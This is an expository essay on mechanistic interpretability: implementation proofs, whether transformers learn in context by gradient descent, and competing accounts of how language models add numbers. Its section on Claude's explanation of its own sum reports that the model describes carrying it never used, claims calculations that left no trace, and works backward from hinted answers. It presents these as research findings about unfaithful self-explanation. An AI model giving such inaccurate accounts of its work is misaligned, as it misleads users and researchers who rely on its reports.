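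*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. Such proofs also guard against the unrestricted mappings that make implementation trivial. A map that contains the answer to every swap wouldn't shorten the proof, since checking its entries would take at least as long as running the network. But a compact proof concerns accuracy, and two rival algorithms that agree on every input might shorten it equally. So far researchers have managed compact proofs only for very small networks. For modular addition, Wu and colleagues cite work by Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, who treated the ReLU units as approximating an integral and used this to bound the network's error. Their work makes precise a step that the original clock account left vague.

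### Networks with a known algorithm

In all these disputes, nobody knew the network's algorithm in advance. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that converts a short human-written program directly into the weights of a transformer, without training. Researchers can then test their methods on a network whose algorithm they already know.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, compiled many programs into transformers and trained another network to recover each program from the weights. The second network reproduced just over 30% of the programs exactly, while more than 70% of its programs computed the right function. So in roughly 40% of cases it found a different program with the right outputs, which a test that compared only outputs would have counted as a success. Some of these may be harmless variants, such as programs that run two independent steps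 in a different order.

Compiled networks are more useful for ruling out bad methods than for confirming good ones. Thurnherr and Riesen attribute part of their success to the simple form of compiled weights, and trained networks are much messier. A method that fails on a compiled network is unlikely to work on a trained one, but a method that succeeds may depend on that simplicity. *Tracr* also acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model. Even when the program is known, it is specified at only one level of detail. A network compiled to run the clock algorithm would also carry out the abstract algorithm of McCracken and colleagues, so whoever designs the test has to decide beforehand which descriptions count as correct.

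Such controls would still have helped with modular addition. A researcher could build one network that adds angles and another that takes midpoints, then check whether a proposed measure distinguishes them before using it on trained networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* did a simple version of this and found the 81% overlap by fitting both formulas to artificial clock and pizza scores.

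## Is learning from examples in a prompt gradient descent?

Researchers proposed the clock and the pizza for small networks trained on one task. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) attributed a textbook algorithm, gradient descent, to transformers in general. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt lists some English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a language model will usually translate it. The model's weights don't change, so it must learn anything it learns from the examples during the forward pass. Gradient descent normally works by changing weights, but the paper proposes that the forward pass trains a second, much smaller model on the examples and then uses it to answer.

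"Transformers learn by gradient descent" can mean four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A transformer can implement gradient descent | A choice of weights that performs it |
| A trained toy model implements it | The weights that training produced, or interventions on intermediate values |
| A trained model's outputs resemble those of gradient descent | A comparison of predictions |
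| A deployed language model uses it | Tests on that language model |

### One step on two points

Suppose the prompt contains two examples, in which x = 1 goes with y = 2 and x = 2 goes with y = 4, and then asks for y when x = 3. The small model is y = wx, and it starts with w = 0. Its error on N examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

A step of gradient descent changes w by −(η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, where η is the learning rate. At w = 0 the sum is (−2)(1) + (−4)(2) = −10. With η = 0.2 and N = 2, w rises to 1, and the prediction for x = 3 is 3. A second step raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, which is closer to the right answer, 6.

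In an attention layer, each position in the prompt collects a value from every other position, multiplied by a score for how well the two positions match. Standard attention uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive shares that add up to one, while linear attention uses the scores as they are. Von Oswald and colleagues chose the weights of a linear attention layer so that the score is the product of the two x's and the value is the error w₀xᵢ − yᵢ at the starting weight w₀. The chosen weights also multiply the total by η/N. For x = 3 and w₀ = 0, the scores are 3 and 6 and the values are −2 and −4. Their products add up to −30, which becomes −3 when multiplied by 0.1. The output stage reverses the sign, so the prediction is 3, as before.

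This proves that a transformer with linear attention can perform the step, but the layer multiplies the same numbers in a different order. We used the examples to find w and then multiplied it by 3, whereas the layer, as calculated here, multiplies each example by 3 and never computes w. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that one layer can equally be described as kernel smoothing, which weights each known answer by how similar its input is to the new one, then adds up the results. The two descriptions coincide when w starts at 0, because the errors are then just the answers with their signs reversed. Gradient descent becomes more distinctive over several steps, because each step uses the errors left by the previous one.

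### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained single linear layers on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples. The layers' predictions closely matched those of one step of gradient descent. Different algorithms could still produce such similar predictions, so they also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, the learned weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets left the error unchanged. The trained and constructed layers got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. Applying either layer repeatedly, with a smaller step size, reduced the error at the same rate for 50 steps.

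This is strong evidence for the second claim, since the weights of such a simple layer are its whole mechanism. Training also had few alternatives. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no other setting of a single linear attention layer does better on this kind of task. The exact solution to our example is w = 10/5, which requires a division. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) explains that attention naturally multiplies its inputs, and that gradient descent replaces the division with repeated multiplication and addition.

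Deeper networks did better than the same number of gradient steps, so the match was less direct. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore compared them with a variant they called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the error changing faster in some directions than in others. To match a five-layer network, they fitted a learning rate and a correction for each layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the weights now increased the error. So for these networks the attribution relies more on outputs, and on an algorithm adjusted to fit them. A single layer of standard softmax attention matched gradient descent poorly, though two heads together could approximate it.

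### Least squares and Newton's method

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reports that a standard transformer trained on the same kind of problem did about as well as least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compares similar networks with several textbook methods, including ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. In our example, least squares gives w = 10/5 = 2, and ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives 10/(5 + 1) = 1.67.

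The algorithm that best matched a network depended on its number of layers. One-layer networks were closest to a step of gradient descent, but still not close to it. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. When the examples contained random noise, a large network matched ridge regression with the statistically best penalty for that amount of noise.

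These results support only the third claim, the as-if claim. Akyürek and colleagues explain that their measure compares outputs "regardless of the algorithm used". Least squares and ridge regression are also functions rather than algorithms, and gradient descent reaches the least-squares answer if it runs long enough. A deep network that matches least squares could therefore be running gradient descent, another known method or a method nobody has described.

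Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results. Their probes could read Σxᵢyᵢ, which is 10 in our example, from around layer 7, and w from around layer 12. A textbook method would compute them in the same order. The probes did worse on a control network whose task did not require learning from its examples. These results are suggestive, but they come only from probes, which worked best when they were non-linear.

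Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared how quickly the predictions improve. Their main candidate was Newton's method for finding an inverse. In our example Σxᵢ² = 5, so the method has to find 1/5 without dividing. It starts with a guess m and repeatedly replaces it with 2m − 5m². Starting from m = 0.1 and setting w = 10m, it gives these predictions for x = 3:

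| Stage | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 5 | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

The methods agree for two stages and both end at 6, so only the stages in between can distinguish them. Fu and colleagues trained a new output stage for each layer of a 12-layer transformer to get its prediction at that point. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still kept up with Newton's method.

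This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in these networks. It doesn't show that they use Newton's method specifically, because BFGS, another fast method, also kept pace with the layers. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, one that takes curvature into account. They also prove that a transformer can run Newton's method with one layer per iteration, plus eight extra layers. This construction shows how a transformer could sensibly do the task, but the trained layers advanced three iterations at a time, so they were not following it.

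This dispute is partly about names, since GD++ also corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's method. Reading the steps from the weights avoids some of the difficulty. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear transformers to fill in missing blocks of matrices. They analyzed the trained layers algebraically, found the same update rule in three settings, and proved that it converges at a second-order rate when the network has all the data. This supports the second claim for linear transformers, but with an algorithm other than plain gradient descent.

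### Inputs from outside the training data

An algorithm for least squares should work on every kind of input. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested whether transformers meet this standard. They trained them on lists of 20 numbers that varied in only 10 of the 20 possible directions, much as pairs of numbers would vary in only one direction if the second number were always zero. Least squares still worked on inputs that varied in the other directions, but the transformers failed.

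Hill and colleagues conclude that the transformers don't implement least squares, gradient descent or similar rules. Their experiment shows that the networks hadn't learned a method that works for all inputs, and that an earlier match in outputs was a poor guide to new cases. It is weaker evidence about how the networks handle familiar inputs. If we trained the single linear layer of von Oswald and colleagues on the same restricted inputs, training would never adjust the weights for the missing directions, because those weights wouldn't affect the error. The layer would fail on the new inputs even if it performed a perfect gradient step on the old ones.

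The lack of precision on familiar inputs is harder to explain away. Hill and colleagues found that the network's error stayed orders of magnitude above that of least squares. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found it levelled off at about 10⁻⁵, a billion times the error gradient descent reaches. Their transformers struggled to learn even simple multiplication precisely. A network that multiplies imprecisely might still follow the steps of a known method, but its outputs alone would be poor evidence of which one.

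### Tests on language models

None of these networks had learned from ordinary text. The best-known evidence for the fourth claim came from a 2023 paper by Damai Dai and colleagues. They compared in-context learning with fine-tuning (further training) on the same examples and found that the two changed a language model's activations in similar ways.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with untrained models, which can't learn in context. The changes to the attention layers' outputs scored about 0.09 on average for both trained and untrained models, on a scale where 1 means that two changes point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. On a second measure, based on which words the model attends to, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. So training may make some difference,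 but most of the similarity was there without it. Deutch and colleagues also found that the original measure is flawed, because it can give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25.

Deutch and colleagues also noticed an important difference between the procedures. During a forward pass, a layer's output can depend only on earlier layers. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer's weights also depends on later layers, because gradient descent works backward from the final error. When they used a version of gradient descent without this dependence, both measures rose on average but were still low.

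Dai and colleagues also meant something different by "gradient descent". They compared in-context learning with training the language model itself, whereas in the regression experiments gradient descent trains a small linear model that exists only in the activations. Evidence from the regression experiments therefore gives little support to their comparison.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, considered both versions. They argued that the order of the examples should make no difference to standard gradient descent, which adds up the errors on all of them before each step. In our calculation, (−2)(1) + (−4)(2) is −10 in either order. But when they gave the language model LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed considerably. Order had a larger effect here than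 when they fine-tuned the model with two versions of gradient descent that do depend on order.

Shen and colleagues also compared the models' ten most probable next words. These lists overlapped more between two runs of in-context learning with the examples in different orders than between in-context learning and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave only 42% accuracy, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69%. They suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognizing a task the model already knows.

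The results on order rule out an exact equivalence with standard gradient descent, but some part of the model could still run an approximate version while other parts respond to the order. Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning only one set of weights in a middle or deep layer, but acknowledge that they couldn't search all the possible parts.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They point out that the weight matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction are almost entirely zeros, while LLaMA's are not. But the output depends only on certain products of those matrices, and many matrices without zeros have the same products. The lack of zeros in LLaMA's weights is therefore evidence against that particular way of writing the construction, not against gradient descent in general.

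### From "can" to "does"

The paper by von Oswald and colleagues contains several of the four claims. According to one section heading, linear attention *can* emulate gradient descent on linear regression, and according to the next, trained transformers *do* mimic it on such tasks. The title doesn't mention linear regression. Their formal hypothesis covers all transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence, which includes most language models. But they expect their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process", a caveat that is also missing from the title.

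Akyürek and colleagues describe their comparison of predictions as evidence at Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system computes rather than how, and call their evidence about intermediate steps preliminary. But in the conclusion they write that transformers "empirically implement this range of algorithms", including methods for which most of the evidence was that the predictions matched.

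Later summaries can omit the remaining qualifications. The literature review in *Context Collapse* (2026) states without qualification that transformers learn by "internally performing updates analogous to gradient descent", and supports this with studies of regression and simplified transformers. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) is more careful. It says it is unclear whether results from simplified settings apply even to standard transformers trained on least squares, and it separates the question of whether a model can express an algorithm from whether it can learn that algorithm from data.

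### An equivalence that holds for every prompt

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) seems to avoid the limits of toy models by proving a result about transformers in general. It shows that adding examples to a prompt has the same effect on the output as changing the weights of a later layer. Suppose an attention layer outputs 2 without the examples and 3 with them, and the next layer multiplies this by a weight of 4. The examples raise the result from 8 to 12. Leaving them out and changing the weight from 4 to 6 would also give 12. The paper's general formula gives the equivalent weight change for whole lists of activations instead of single numbers.

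Adding the examples one at a time gives a series of equivalent weights, and Dherin and colleagues show how to write this series as gradient descent. But they point out that this works for any series of changes, because one can choose an error function with the right slope for each step. The equivalence holds for every prompt, even one without examples, and for untrained weights. It also needs a different weight change for each new question, while ordinary training produces one set of weights for all questions. Dherin and colleagues say that the model never carries out this equivalent computation.

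The theorem is therefore not evidence that transformers implement gradient descent in the sense that matters here. As with the mapping for Putnam's rock, the structure comes from whoever writes the description. The experiments are more informative. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the equivalent weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from actual fine-tuning on the same examples, and reduced the error in a similar way. The algebra doesn't guarantee this similarity, so it is evidence of a resemblance, though only in a toy model.

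*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theorem to more realistic transformers and suggests testing it on large models. Agreement between the two outputs in a large model would only confirm the algebra. A more useful test would compare the equivalent weight changes with those from fine-tuning, and repeat the comparison on an untrained copy of the model.

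## Approximate algorithms: how language models add

Language models usually add correctly, but not always. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, gets 80.5% of sums right when both numbers are below 100, so no correct addition algorithm matches its behavior exactly. The same problem arose for the same-or-different network whose only error is to treat one pair of different objects as the same. Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, that network strictly implements a clumsy algorithm that includes the exception, rather than the simple algorithm without it.

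The choice of algorithm affects whether the network can be said to misrepresent its input. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria for when an internal state represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can get the property wrong. If the network implements the simple algorithm, its state wrongly represents the odd pair as the same, which helps to explain the wrong answer. If it implements the clumsy algorithm, the state means "the same, or this particular pair", so it is correct. Saying that a network misrepresents something therefore sometimes requires choosing the algorithm that matches its behaviour less accurately.

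One reason to prefer a simple algorithm is that it may predict more. A clumsy algorithm for GPT-J would need a list of about 1,950 exceptions among the 10,000 sums, and the list wouldn't help predict GPT-J's answer to 127 + 64. But this favors a simple algorithm only if GPT-J nearly follows one, and researchers have given very different descriptions of how it and similar models add.

### A bag of heuristics

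In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They swapped activations between problems to find the parts that affect the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign's position. Units in the upper half of the network then produce the answer. When the researchers kept this circuit and set everything else to its average activation, the right answer kept 96% of its score on average. In the upper layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

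Many of these units had a recognizable pattern. One responded strongly to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its outgoing weights raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, when a number had a remainder of 2 after division by 5, or when the two numbers were equal. For 226 − 68, many such rules each add a little to the score of 158, which ends up highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are separate and work in no particular order. They conclude that the models neither memorize every problem nor use a general algorithm.

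A program matched units to rules by comparing the problems that activated a unit most with those the rule picks out. If at least 60% were the same, the unit counted as implementing the rule. The program classified 91% of the important units this way. However, Nikankin and colleagues wrote the list of rules after looking at the units, and the list included ranges of several lengths and remainders for eleven divisors. With so many rules, some matches could be accidental. They acknowledge that they may have imposed human categories on the models.

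They also switched off all the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell by an average of 29%, from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. This confirms that the units matter for those problems, but it is weaker evidence for the rules. The program had matched units to rules by which problems activate them, and switching off the units that are most active on a problem should reduce accuracy on it whether or not the rule describes what they do.

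The wrong answers are more relevant to the puzzle about exceptions. They may occur because too few rules apply to those problems, or because the rules that apply give the right answer too little support. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more units applied to the problems with wrong answers, but together they supported the correct number slightly less. So the errors may come from the usual mechanism giving the correct answer too little support, rather than from special rules for those problems. However, both the difference and the sample were small.

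### Numbers on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add numbers below 100. They concluded that all three use the clock, the method of adding angles that researchers had proposed for small networks.

Their evidence starts with how the models represent numbers. The activations for a number a closely fit a shape they call a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of four periods T:

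helix(a) = C[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a table of fitted weights. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 are all in the same place. Adding 27 and 64 then becomes four small problems:

| Period | Position of 27 | Position of 64 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 27 | 64 | 91 |

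The largest circle already gives 91, and the straight line can distinguish 91 from 191. But neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, compared with 36° on the period-10 circle and 180° on the period-2 circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that models need the small circles because the large ones are imprecise. None of the four problems requires a carry.

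To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and inserted activations for the right one. The real activations raised the score of the right answer by 8.34, the fitted helix by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal role, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any arrangement.

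Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the helices through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They suspect that the middle layers combine the two helices into one using the formula for the cosine of a sum, but they couldn't isolate this step.

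"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" presents the helix for the sum as compelling evidence that GPT-J uses the clock method. That seems too strong, because the pizza method or a table of digit pairs could also leave the sum on a circle. The paper also models the input to individual units as waves in a, b and a + b, but such waves don't distinguish the clock from the pizza either. The results are good evidence of how GPT-J represents the numbers and where the sum appears, but much weaker evidence of how it adds them. The paper acknowledges that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

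### Months added as numbers

A circle in the activations can also suggest the wrong algorithm. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it computes the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, rather than by going halfway around the circle.

Researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. At the last position in the question, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with over 95% success just before the units of layer 18, and they could swap the answer immediately after those units. They found no reliable circle of months for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25, so the addition seems to happen before the circle appears.

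In the most informative experiment, Feucht and colleagues copied activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum. Copying from "six months after August" made Llama output 14. This is evidence against layer 18 working on a circle of twelve months, where 2 and 14 would be the same. Such swaps produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, made Llama answer "February". Feucht and colleagues had run DAS separately for each task and hadn't trained it to turn months into numbers, so this result is much harder to attribute to the search than an ordinary high score would be.

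They also found 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that do addition with months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The units form clusters, each working on a circle with a different period. The periods include 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers but not a cycle of seven days or twelve months.

When Feucht and colleagues tried to control Llama's answers by setting its position on these circles directly, they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". Activations that large are far outside the model's normal range, so the swaps between tasks are better evidence.

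Feucht and colleagues call the method "base-10 addition", which readers could mistake for the schoolbook method. On the circle with period 10, 6 and 8 add to 4, and nothing carries over to the tens. If Llama adds like this, it doesn't need a carry, which fits the evidence that the carry variable other researchers found in it was spurious.

This account also explains some of Llama's mistakes. Llama answered 82% of the questions about months correctly when the answer was at most a year away, but did worse when the count had to go past December, as in "twenty months after October", which it got wrong. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from such failed questions into ordinary sums, the correct total (30 in this example) came out 63% of the time. Llama had often added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month. We can reasonably call these errors slips because we can identify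 which step worked and which failed, which a list of exceptions wouldn't show.

### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59. It found that one path estimates the size of the sum while another, working in parallel, determines its last digit. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. This resembles the method of adding by estimate and last digit, although Claude's estimate needn't come from rounding to the nearest ten.

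The path for the last digit includes something like an entry in a lookup table, which is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. It is also active in some text that contains no written sum. In a list of references, for instance, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the entry does the same job in different contexts, which a test on plain sums could not have provided.

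Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of the results may be artifacts of the tools. So these paths are part of how Claude adds, but there may be others.

### Whether the accounts conflict

| Account | Models | What it mainly describes |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | What individual units respond to, and which answers they support |
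| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | How activations represent the two numbers and their sum |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The paths from the two numbers to the answer |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | An adding step that several tasks share |

Two of the accounts cover both GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully reconcile them. Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same units at different levels. Suppose a unit's input follows a wave with period 5 that peaks at numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The wave is 1 at those numbers, 0.31 at their neighbors and −0.81 at the rest. If the unit becomes active only above 0.5, it responds only to numbers with that remainder, which is one of the heuristics in the bag. Similarly, a wave with a long period can produce a rule about a range. Rough size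 and last digit could be a coarser description of large and small circles, but we would need evidence from Claude to know whether it uses circles.

But waves don't explain everything. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important units with fitted waves, performance fell to about 75% of its level with the real inputs. The lost performance could depend partly on rules that don't follow waves of these periods. Nikankin and colleagues also argue that waves are only part of the mechanism.

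Whether models do arithmetic "without algorithms" depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined. A fixed set of rules, together with the instruction to add up their support and choose the highest total, is a specified set of steps and therefore an algorithm, although a long one. The more important claim is that the rules have no common organization. The clusters in Llama are evidence against this for addition, but they involve only 28 units in one layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues studied 3,200 units for each of four operations. An account of addition also may not extend to all arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix explained some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, less well than a general statistical summary of the activations did.

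The claim that GPT-J adds with a helix may not hold for all addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right with numbers below 100, but Nikankin and colleagues report only 23% for numbers up to 300. Only the first study's prompts contained instructions, so larger numbers may not explain the whole difference. But Kantamneni and Tegmark also noticed that the way GPT-J represents numbers changes abruptly at 100. The claim should therefore be limited to smaller numbers until someone tests it on larger ones.

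A model could combine the last digits of two numbers by looking up the pair in a table or by rotating through an angle. Both methods turn 6 and 9 into 5. To distinguish them, one could move the first number halfway between 6 and 7 on the circle with period 10. A rotation should put the sum halfway between 5 and 6, while a table has no entry for that input. The test would create an unnatural activation, so a strange result would prove little, but a smooth change in the sum would favor rotation.

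Both research groups that studied GPT-J intervened mainly on problems it had answered correctly. This reduces noise but leaves open whether the same mechanism produces the wrong answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also expect other models to need different methods. Gemma-2-9B, for example, reads each digit separately and has to combine them, and larger models may learn other algorithms, so we can't assume that a current model adds the way GPT-J does.

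### Claude's explanation of its own sum

When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had used this method. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. The explanation and the answer may therefore come from different mechanisms.

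Quine held that a person is guided by a rule only if they can state it. Here Claude states a rule that fits its correct answers but, as far as anyone can tell, didn't guide it, so stating a rule isn't enough to show that a system follows it. A researcher who took Claude's explanation as evidence would conclude that the model does column addition, and might wrongly expect it to make mistakes such as forgetting to carry.

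Researchers can still use the explanation as a source of hypotheses. They can look for a carry and intervene on it in the same way whether the idea came from Claude, a textbook or their own imagination. They should trust these tests much more than the explanation, but a negative result isn't conclusive when their method captures only part of the computation.

Some of Claude's accounts do match its mechanism. Anthropic describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64, where Claude's written steps matched internal activity for the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward to find steps that led to it. A reader could find all three accounts equally convincing.

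An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have helped produce that answer. But if the model writes "carry the 1" before answering, later forward passes can use those words, so the written carry may become a real step in the calculation. Researchers can test this by changing the written carry to 0 and checking whether the answer drops by ten.

### Finding the inputs where an attribution holds

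Researchers can look for the inputs on which a simple algorithm holds, instead of choosing between that algorithm and one with a list of exceptions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. It starts with an algorithm and an alignment whose interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is above chance but not perfect.

Two inputs are interchange-consistent if swapping each variable between them, in both directions, has the effect the algorithm predicts. The method draws a graph with a point for each input and a line between each consistent pair. In a clique, a group where every point has a line to every other, the attribution passes every swap. Large cliques are hard to find, and a single failed swap can break one up, so Li and colleagues accept groups with at least 98% of the possible lines. The attribution holds almost exactly within such a group.

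The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Test swaps between pairs of inputs and look for a large, densely connected group.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether new inputs belong to the group.

Li and colleagues first tried this on a version of GPT-2 they had trained on a logic task, where the right answer is "true" if conditions A and B both hold, or if C holds. Each condition holds half the time. They looked for a variable that contains the final answer and found a candidate in an early position with an IIA of about 0.78.

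The method put most of the inputs where A and B don't both hold into one group. For these inputs, the final answer is always the same as C, so the candidate variable could pass every swap within the group even if it held only C. It would then fail some swaps between groups. Suppose A and B both hold in the base but not in the source, and C holds in neither. Copying the final answer from the source would change the output to "false", but copying only C would leave it "true".

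If the variable contained only C, the prediction would fail when C is false in the source and exactly one of the two inputs satisfies both A and B. This happens with probability 1/2 × 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.1875, so the IIA should be about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. The score was therefore imperfect because the researchers had given the variable the wrong name, not because the network computed the answer unreliably.

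The swaps also worked within the other group, where A and B both hold. But the right answer there is always "true", so swaps within the group can't show whether the variable contains the answer, C or nothing at all. Before relying on a group, researchers should check that a wrong hypothesis could have failed on it. For instance, the hypothesis that a model adds without carrying couldn't fail on sums that need no carry.

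The classifier also helps researchers check whether the group is just a collection of inputs that happened to pass. In the logic task, classifiers could predict which group a new input belonged to, using either the truth of A, B and C or the network's internal activity. This suggests that the boundary between the groups was real. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which revealed A as another variable. They eventually recovered the whole structure from a hypothesis that had contained only the final answer. Researchers can use a failed attribution to find variables they hadn't proposed, but they still need suitable features to describe the groups, and in this task the relevant conditions were already known.

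The method leaves out wrong answers at the start, so it can't explain GPT-J's 1,950 errors. It could show whether the helix account works for all the sums GPT-J gets right or only for some kinds.

### Predicting which answers will be right

If a model gets familiar questions right by following an algorithm, checking for the algorithm's variables should help predict whether it will get unfamiliar ones right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one, a language model had to judge whether an item's price was between two limits. Its accuracy fell when the researchers changed details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with the Turkish lira sign.

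Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, predicts whether a model's answer to a new question is right without the researchers needing to know the right answer. Suppose the model answers "yes" when asked whether an item that costs 7 lira is between 5 and 9 lira. The researchers copy the activations of a relevant variable from this question into several familiar questions that the model answers correctly. If the model now tends to answer "yes" to those as well, the variable was probably carrying the answer in the usual way, and the method predicts that the original "yes" is right. If it doesn't, the model may have reached its original answer by some other route, so the method gives that answer a lower score.

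Another method, value probing, measures how far the variable is from the boundary between its possible values. A price comparison far from the boundary is more likely to be right than one near it.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained on activations that had no known role in the task. They measured how often a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The new methods did about as well as confidence or slightly better on familiar questions, and clearly better on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar questions, counterfactual simulation improved the average by 13.84% over earlier methods.

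This is some of the best evidence that attributions can be useful beyond the inputs researchers used to establish them. But it doesn't prove that the model uses the variable. Suppose a direction that plays no part in the model's answer still separates prices inside the limits from prices outside them, even in lira, and an alignment map links it to the output. Copying it would then reproduce the model's answer only when that answer is right, so the method would predict the model's errors well even though the variable was a parasite feature. Researchers would still need to test whether removing the variable damages the model's answers.

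The method also predicts only whether the model's answer is right, not which wrong answer it will give, so different algorithms that share the same variable could do equally well. Even so, it gives a practical reason to prefer a simple algorithm to one with a list of exceptions. A list of the prices that a model misjudges in dollars doesn't help researchers predict its errors in lira, but they can check whether the variable for the comparison still works for prices in lira.
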